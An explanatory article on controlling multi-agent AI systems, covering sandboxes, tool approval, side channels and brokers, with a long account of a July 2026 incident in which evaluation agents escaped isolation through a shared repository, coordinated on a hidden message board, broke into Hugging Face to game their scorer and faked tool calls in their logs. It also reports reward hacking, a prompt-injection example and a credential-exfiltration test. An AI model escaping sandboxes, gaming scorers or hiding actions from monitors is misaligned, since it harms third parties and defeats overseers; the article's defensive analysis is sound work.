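# Controls on Multi-Agent AI Systems: Communication, Tool Access, Network Boundaries and Activity Across Runs

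## Agents, runs and the points where a developer can intervene

Controls on multi-agent AI systems are the limits, monitors and stopping mechanisms that a developer puts around a group of AI agents working at the same time. An agent here is a language model that loops through planning, acting with software tools and observing the results. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose behaviour depends on one another's messages or actions. Its developer must determine which agents may communicate, which tools and network destinations they can reach, and what their actions add up to over many tasks, all of which hardly arise with a single chatbot.

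Agents can depend on one another without anyone intending it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted companies for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, with coding products the main exception. But agents that work for different employees still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code, where one agent's edit can change what another does. A developer has the most control over these interactions when it governs every agent in the system, which is the simplest of the three tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

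### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. To request an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a search engine and the words to search for. The harness then runs the tool, refuses to run it, or waits for a person to approve the call. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading AI developers share security advice. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) treats the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement because an agent's actions pass through it.

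Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an employee who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, that result goes back to the model, which might then ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before trying again. Nobody wrote that step into a script. (Anthropic uses "harness" more widely, to include the instructions that the model receives. The narrower sense, software only, keeps apart two things that fail in different ways.)

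A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's code can read, change or reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a simple one in which code that Claude writes in the chat product runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for a single session. A sandbox can limit actions that the harness cannot, because the harness receives only the tool call, and a single approved call may start a program that opens hundreds of files and connections.

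A run is one attempt at one task, by one agent or one authorised team of agents, from start to termination. Its trajectory is the ordered record of reasoning, tool calls and results. Information often carries over from one run to another because many agents keep memory files or a workspace between sessions. Anthropic warns that hostile text in those files or that workspace loads again each time the agent starts.

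### One task, an orchestrator and two subagents

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task and delegates the parts to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a system that works this way. If a user asks for a list of companies that make AI agents, the orchestrator works out an approach and saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off the orchestrator's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It might then create two subagents, one to look for companies that sell coding agents and another for companies that sell customer-service agents. Each subagent has its own tools and working text. It searches the web, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings. The orchestrator combines the findings, creates more subagents if gaps remain, and passes the result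 to another agent that adds citations.

The developer can intervene as soon as the orchestrator sends its messages. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic learned this from orchestrators that sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In the 2025 design, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, so all messages during the search travelled through two sanctioned channels, meaning paths that the developer provided and can inspect. A developer could read, log or hold anything on them.

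Developers can also intervene at tool calls. A subagent that compiles a list of companies needs a search tool but not email, so the harness can withhold email altogether. In some Anthropic products, the user can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Reading a calendar might run freely, for example, while sending an invitation waits for approval. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of the requests they saw. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that people pay less attention the more requests they see, and a group of agents working in parallel produces many more requests. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review each output from such groups.

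The subagents' searches also produce network traffic, which the sandbox can limit separately. Its rules on egress (traffic leaving a controlled environment) determine which destinations the subagent's code can reach, regardless of what the harness has approved.

The developer can also record what agents do. Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, and users complained that agents missed obvious information. The engineers could not tell why until they added full tracing of the agents' actions. Keeping such records across runs also lets the developer look for things that no single trajectory contains, such as forty runs in a week that all contacted the same unfamiliar server, or a file from one run that influenced another run the next day.

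### Preventing, detecting and responding

Controls at all these points differ in when they act. Prevention makes an action impossible or stops it before it takes effect. For example, an agent cannot leak passwords or access keys that are kept out of its sandbox. Detection reveals that an agent has done something or is trying to. Response covers what happens next, such as ending the run, revoking access, undoing a change or calling a person.

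Detection is more useful the earlier it happens. Anthropic points out that once hostile text has led an agent to send private data out through a permitted connection, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. By then, prevention has failed and the developer has no obvious signal to respond to.

One mechanism can block a tool call, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it takes all three actions, blocking the call before it runs.

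Developers can also respond by changing the controls. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks and saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before it restored limited use. Such monitoring can catch a sequence of steps that is objectionable even though each step looks acceptable.

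### Rules in software and instructions to the model

Controls also differ in whether they depend on the model's behavior. If a sandbox has no route to an address, a tool call run inside it can't reach that address, however the call is worded. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Anthropic says that training and prompts shape only what an agent "tends to do".

Instructions can fail even when a model arguably obeys them. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting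 anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the Anthropic statement in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A software block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip. It would probably have stopped many harmless tasks too, since many websites use forms for ordinary searches. And a developer who did not think of forms when writing the instructions might not have thought to block them in software either.

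The case for software controls is stronger when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send stored credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the legitimate user, defences designed to detect departures from the user's wishes could not flag it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the agent.

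Classifiers fall somewhere in between. Software blocks the action, but it relies on a statistical judgement that is sometimes wrong. Claude Code's automatic approval mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls probabilistic and hard limits deterministic. It sees a place for both, because hard limits strict enough to work alone may leave an agent of little use.

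### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Suppose that every agent in a system has passed its own safety tests. This is weaker evidence about the system than it seems, because the tests leave out what the agents do to each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identified six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation controls all the agents:

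- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input;
- inter-agent communication failures;
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same cases;
- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce a peer's error instead of checking it;
- deficient theory of mind, in which an agent works from a wrong picture of what the others know or intend;
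- mixed motive dynamics.

Communication failures are perhaps the clearest case of agents that are safe individually becoming unsafe together, because neither agent has to malfunction. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in a city. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it has stopped deteriorating but is still too fragile for a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again, worse than before. Testing either agent alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

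Mixed motive dynamics appear when agents have conflicting goals. In another invented case, a retailer's inventory agent must keep products in stock, while a cash-flow agent must keep money from being tied up in unsold goods. The inventory agent raises its orders, the cash-flow agent delays them, and the inventory agent then marks every order as critical. When the cash-flow agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, the inventory agent begins to split large orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase satisfies the rule, so a check on single orders would pass them all, but the company loses its bulk discounts and runs short of some goods while overstocking others.

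These illustrations show only that the mechanisms are possible, but some measurements also support the list. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite work by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This overlap weakens the argument that more agents should mean more safety because they can vote and catch each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues accept that voting sometimes corrects individual errors, but it works best when errors are independent, and such frequent overlap shows that these errors are not independent.

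The opportunities for interaction also multiply faster than the agents. Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Three agents form 3 pairs, 10 form 45 and 100 form 4,950. Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A group of 1,200 agents forms 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs, and doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple that.

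The formula counts possible links, but a developer can provide far fewer. If one of the 1,200 agents is an orchestrator and the rest can exchange messages only with it, there are 1,199 permitted channels. The number of links stays this low only if the agents have no side channel, meaning a way to pass messages through something that wasn't intended for communication. A single storage area that all the agents can read and write would reconnect every pair.

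### Four sources of trouble

Controls must address human misuse, hostile text that an agent reads, misaligned pursuit of a task, and plain error. Anthropic groups the last two as model misbehaviour, but they are worth separating because progress in capability may reduce error while making misaligned pursuit worse. Anthropic itself observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

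Misuse can be mundane, as when a user who finds a security check annoying tells the agent to get around it. Hostile text can cause harm even when the user has done nothing wrong. For example, if an agent is sorting an inbox and one email contains an instruction to ignore earlier orders and forward the last ten messages to a stranger, a vulnerable model might comply. Security engineers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

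In misaligned pursuit of a task, a model takes a harmful step that nobody asked for. Claude models have searched a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test they were supposed to solve. Anthropic also reviewed more serious incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and found what it called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

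Errors can arise without an attacker or a misdirected goal, and in a group of agents they can be surprisingly persistent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and file storage. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for more than eight hours each over four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. The search ended only when a person intervened.

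## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No human had told them to. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared service, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Of the agent incidents catalogued in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), this one is the most widely covered, with published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators.

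### Early signs, May 12 to July 4

The problem began during training, two months before the attack, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's agents ran their code in sandboxes, many without internet access. OpenAI gave the agents shared credentials for Artifactory, an internally hosted repository of software packages, so that they could still install software.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whoever found the note to upload the file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because the shared credentials already allowed it.

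By May 26, agents were also reaching the internet through Artifactory, which had its own connection for fetching packages. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

A stronger signal came on June 27, the day after agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

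### Repair and return, July 4 to July 8

Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down late on July 4. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and, on July 6, switched to a rebuilt copy. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the board or see its significance, although responders had identified it on June 27. The responders repaired a compromised server and restarted the evaluations on July 7.

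The main evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

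Agents regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) on July 8 and were leaving each other messages by the afternoon. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### The intrusion, July 9 to July 13

Agents first took over a customer's sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, an agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and by that afternoon they could run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

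The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI, they ran code on a total of 41 production workers (server processes that handle datasets). They also downloaded four private code repositories and took production credentials and some internal data.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including those leading the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The outside investigators suspect an external process ended those runs but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they had administrator access to a research cluster by July 19.

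### Detection and disclosure, July 16 to July 21

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The disclosure describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, but does not identify whose system it was. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's security software connected the first signals as parts of an attack but did not mark the alert as critical or call the on-call team.

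OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, 68 days after the first note and six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory. This alert led responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion into its systems, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

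### What the outside investigators could see

Greenblatt, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 trajectories, including the models' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

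The first batches of trajectories, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators said so in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back to study a much larger set. To check how complete that set was, they drew 100 messages at random, looked for the tool call that had written each one, and found 93 of the calls. They estimate that their data cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13.

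Judging by their figures, few agents seem to have found the board, but most of those that stayed on it joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of those launched. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Access to the board seems to have greatly affected whether an agent joined the attack, although agents that stayed there for hours may also have been unusually inclined to cooperate.

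The message count comes from sorting a stored record, so it is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers, which depends on a classifier. Most trajectories were far too long for people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found errors in its analysis and a bias towards the agents it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked.

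The record may also be unreliable in places. Agents developed ways to make their trajectories show a different tool call from the one they had run. Greenblatt and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 trajectories, about 7%, and all the cases they found were small tests. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless graders and monitors read a different record from the one that OpenAI gave the investigators. Faked tool calls matter for any control that relies on reading trajectories, since a monitor can only judge the actions it is shown.

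### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. According to the investigators, however, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks within hours of starting the main board, so in one sense they already had the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. An agent with an impossible task could not pass that check honestly. Agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

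Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' trajectories. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or trajectories for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The two motives also often overlap, since another agent's trajectory might reveal something about scoring as well as a solution.

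OpenAI's later accounts are closer to this view. Its August summary describes agents that kept working on Hugging Face days after they had the right flag because they were worried about the scorer, but the technical report still emphasizes the search for solutions more. Both sides agree that the agents were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

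Agents trying to learn how they will be judged have a reason to search almost anywhere. If the agents had been looking only for the answers, a developer could have removed much of their reason to search by keeping answer keys off any system they might reach.

Many agents also worked for the group at some disadvantage to themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others passed on. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

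### Unsolved tasks and long runs

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

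OpenAI also found that agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the board. It interprets this as a sign that long effort on a hopeless task pushes a model toward riskier methods. But an agent that works longer also has more time to come across the board. A larger budget increases the risk under either explanation, and the published figures do not separate the two.

Training had prepared the research model for this. OpenAI's review found that the model had sometimes earned reward by going beyond the limits set for it. For example, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the model, such probing of limits and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common.

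OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) counters that none of these components is unusual, and its argument is more convincing. More than a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved, OpenAI trains agents to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The full combination may still have been uncommon, but each part was in place well before July 8.

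### Agents that declined

Some agents saw what was happening and refused to take part. One noted that others on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's machines and concluded: "clearly unethical. We won't." Another posted its refusal on the board. Agents also objected to particular tactics. One asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset to request access, proposing to send the email from a sandbox that agents had already hacked. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

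OpenAI presents these cases as evidence that some ethical limits survived. Greenblatt and colleagues put more weight on how rarely those limits made a difference. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued, sometimes because other agents were doing it. OpenAI itself describes one agent that had doubts but went ahead when another posted "GO".

No agent in the investigators' data tried to alert a human. A search of all the trajectories found between three and six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not part of their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A refusal therefore removed one agent from the attack but did not stop the others. Any of the agents that declined could have alerted OpenAI if they had had a reporting channel and a habit of using it.

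### Which controls were missing, weak or switched off

OpenAI had no effective control over communication between agents. It relied on separate sandboxes to keep them apart, but every sandbox could reach the same Artifactory repository, which became a side channel. Artifactory was apparently never designed to isolate its users from one another. Removing the shared credentials in July did not solve the problem, because agents found another way to write messages within a day of the restart. After the attack, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

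OpenAI ran the evaluation without the tool controls it uses in its products: instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and a second model that can review risky tool calls before they run. There was a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since they would have blocked the hacking that the evaluation was meant to measure. That reason hardly applies to tool calls aimed at computers outside the test.

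In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but such a reduction might offer limited protection when tens of thousands of agents run at once, because a single agent was enough to start the main board.

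The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked at least one agent on July 9, but the network boundary was still insufficient. Artifactory needed internet access to work, and previously unknown flaws in it let agents use that connection for other purposes. This was a transitive path, an indirect route through a service the agents were allowed to use. OpenAI has since redesigned the network to restrict such paths.

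OpenAI could detect some activity across runs, but its coverage was incomplete and its response was weak. Its security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The June alert did not stop the run, and the July 5 alert led to a repair and a restart. OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This monitoring covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

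### What the incident shows about ordinary deployments

A single incident cannot show how often agents will behave this way, and several of the conditions were unusual. The agents' task was to hack something, many of them could not succeed honestly, and most ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The share of agents that joined the attack is not a reliable estimate of the risk to a company that runs a few agents on solvable tasks with production safeguards on.

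The hacking test does not explain all of the agents' behavior. The agent that left the first note was looking for a protein database file. Four days earlier, an agent with a spreadsheet task had tried to break into Artifactory because it could not open some linked documents. Both cases show that an agent can look for a way around its limits when an everyday task is blocked. They do not show what a customer's agent would do, because both agents were in training, where the safeguards of OpenAI's products were also missing.

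Later experiments have reproduced parts of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, listing a shared message board in one line of configuration was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. No rule in that setting forbade messaging. The credential sharing that had helped the attack on Hugging Face did not recur, because none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board.

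*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction that went further, using GLM 5.2. The researchers gave the model an impossible task and a board that already contained ways to reach the internet, and it tried to retrieve the solution with a stolen credential. Because GLM 5.2 comes from another developer, this result makes it less likely that the behaviour is peculiar to OpenAI's training. But the researchers had supplied the board and indicated where the solutions were, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would get that far without help. Agents in these tests rarely expressed ethical reservations while working, but when asked to reflect afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong.

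## Limiting which agents can communicate

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes and no tool for messaging one another, yet about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. A list of each agent's messaging tools would not have revealed this possibility. It is safer to treat anything that one agent can change and another can observe as a communication channel. By that definition, Artifactory, the shared package repository, was a channel before any agent used it as one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that agents could see signs of the packages that agents in other sandboxes were installing. OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote there on their own initiative to April 20, 22 days before the first message.

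### Sanctioned channels, shared memory and side channels

OpenAI provides its models with a sanctioned channel, the collaboration tool through which they launch subagents and exchange information with them.

Shared memory is storage that several agents read and write as part of their work, such as a project folder or a running list of findings. The developer provides it too, but the text in it usually has no named recipient, and an agent may read it days after another agent wrote it. Even an empty file can influence the agents that read it, as the search for the imaginary contact list in AI Village showed.

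Side channels are the hardest to list in advance, because almost any shared resource can become one.

### Confinement and noninterference

Computer scientists were working on this problem half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. The program might write to storage that an outsider can read. It might hide information in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its own use, which the owner has to see. Or it might use what Lampson called a covert channel, something with no communicative purpose at all, such as its effect on how fast the computer runs for everyone else. ("Side channel", as used here, covers both storage and covert channels.)

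Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A weaker rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. OpenAI's July environment broke this rule. The sandboxes confined the agents, but the agents could call Artifactory, which served many sandboxes at once and stored what the agents left there.

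According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels, the third class, seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a precise test for whether a channel exists. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For two agents, A and B, take any sequence of actions *s* by both of them, and let *s*′ be the same sequence with all of A's actions deleted. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *s*,

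what B sees after *s* = what B sees after *s*′.

Suppose A saves a file called "notes" in a shared folder and B then lists the folder. B sees "notes", but would see an empty folder if we deleted A's action, so A interferes with B. If each agent has its own folder, B sees an empty folder either way. But if both folders are on one disk and A fills it, B's next attempt to save a file fails when it would otherwise have succeeded, so the disk is still a channel. The definition applies to one direction at a time, so a developer can let a reviewing agent read a worker's output while requiring that the reviewer never affect the worker.

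A proof of noninterference holds whatever the model does, because it concerns the storage and software around the model. But it depends on how completely it describes what B can see. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the description includes everything the system outputs to a user. If the description leaves out how long a request takes, the proof does not cover messages sent through delays.

Strict noninterference in both directions would also prevent agents from working together. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) covers the more useful case where A may influence B only through a mediator. The policy is a graph with arrows from A to the mediator and from the mediator to B, but none from A to B. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption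 unit, but the address has to stay readable, so it travels through a bypass. The policy guarantees that nothing gets out except through the encryption unit or the bypass, but not that the bypass carries only addresses. Rushby treats the mediator's own behaviour as a separate problem.

### Fixing who may write to whom

The simplest control on communication between agents is a table of permitted senders and recipients. The harness checks each message against the table and blocks any that is not allowed, regardless of its wording.

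*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) takes four common layouts from Guo and colleagues. In a layered system, messages pass from one stage to the next. In a centralised system, they go through a hub, such as an orchestrator that directs subagents. In a decentralised system, agents write to each other directly. In a shared message pool, all agents use one store. The pool gives a developer the least control, since anything one agent writes can reach every other agent.

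Several studies have measured how the layout of links between agents affects the spread of errors. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) started with 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The researchers changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and counted how often the group's final answer went from right to wrong. They began with every agent linked to every other and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The planted error did the most damage in the fully linked group, and the chain reduced its effect by up to 19%, a fairly small gain for removing most of the links.

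Hostile instructions can spread in a similar way. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread as an infection among five agents. A chain of five has 4 one-way links, a star with two-way traffic has 8, and a complete network has 20. The researchers compared their model with logs of real attacks on systems built with common agent frameworks. CrewAI and LangGraph ran as stars, and LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, so differences between the logs could come from the frameworks as well as the layouts.

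A star layout has few links to monitor, but *BlindGuard* (2025) rates it as high risk because its hub can reach every other agent. With one of the defences it compared, attacks succeeded in up to 28.7% of cases in stars and 26.0% in trees in one series of tests, up to 28.3% and 23.3% in a second, and up to 8.1% in both layouts in a third. The differences are small, and the star can also help the defender. In one case, the attack started at an outer agent and the defence wrongly flagged the harmless hub, but the attack spread no further because the outer agents had no links to each other.

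A table of permitted links stops direct messages between agents that have no reason to communicate. It does not stop an agent from relaying a message to others, and it has no effect on side channels such as Artifactory, which would have stayed open in July even with a perfectly enforced table.

How much these limits hurt teamwork depends on the task. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that debate between agents does not consistently beat having them answer separately and vote. A developer may therefore lose little by cutting the links between agents on tasks they can answer separately and vote on. The paper also cites a finding that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors while preserving useful information. Agents that build parts of one program probably need more contact, because one agent's change can break another's work.

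### Passing messages through a broker

A broker is software that receives every message between agents before the recipient does. It checks the sender and recipient, examines the content, records the message and then delivers, holds or rejects it. A broker is a practical form of Rushby's mediator, and it works only if the agents have no other way to communicate.

A broker that checks messages one at a time can miss an instruction that agents assemble over several steps. *SafeFlow* (2026) combines messages with plans, tool records and earlier decisions to trace information from its source to the action that uses it. Three defences it was compared with checked only the prompt and the pending action. SafeFlow applies fixed rules to the path it traces, but it relies partly on language models to reconstruct that path, so the same traffic may produce different results at different times.

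Inspection also depends on the inspector understanding the messages. Reid and colleagues list communication drifting until humans can no longer understand it among the risks of multi-agent systems, and the July message board shows how this can happen. Agents there ran abbreviations, task names and nicknames together into long strings. Greenblatt and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after the first. An automated broker might do better than three people with little time, but it would have to judge each message before delivering it. Even a readable message can carry a prearranged meaning that no inspector would notice.

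A broker can also restrict information based on where it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts ordinary access control, which allows or denies access at the point of request, with information-flow control, which attaches a label to data and follows it through the system. For example, if an agent reads a confidential file, a label on its later messages can stop them from reaching an agent that posts in public. However, a language model mixes everything in its working text, and no reliable method shows which inputs shaped a given sentence. A cautious system therefore labels everything an agent writes after reading confidential data as confidential. The label spreads to each agent that receives this output, so more and more harmless work is restricted.

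*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback in a simulation without language models. The researchers divided tasks of 20 tool calls among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that touched sensitive information, even just to pass it on, was permanently labeled sensitive. They used the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one as a stand-in for blocked work. With four sensitive calls per task, this share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star than under ideal direct links, 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A mesh, in which every agent is linked to every other, matched the ideal.

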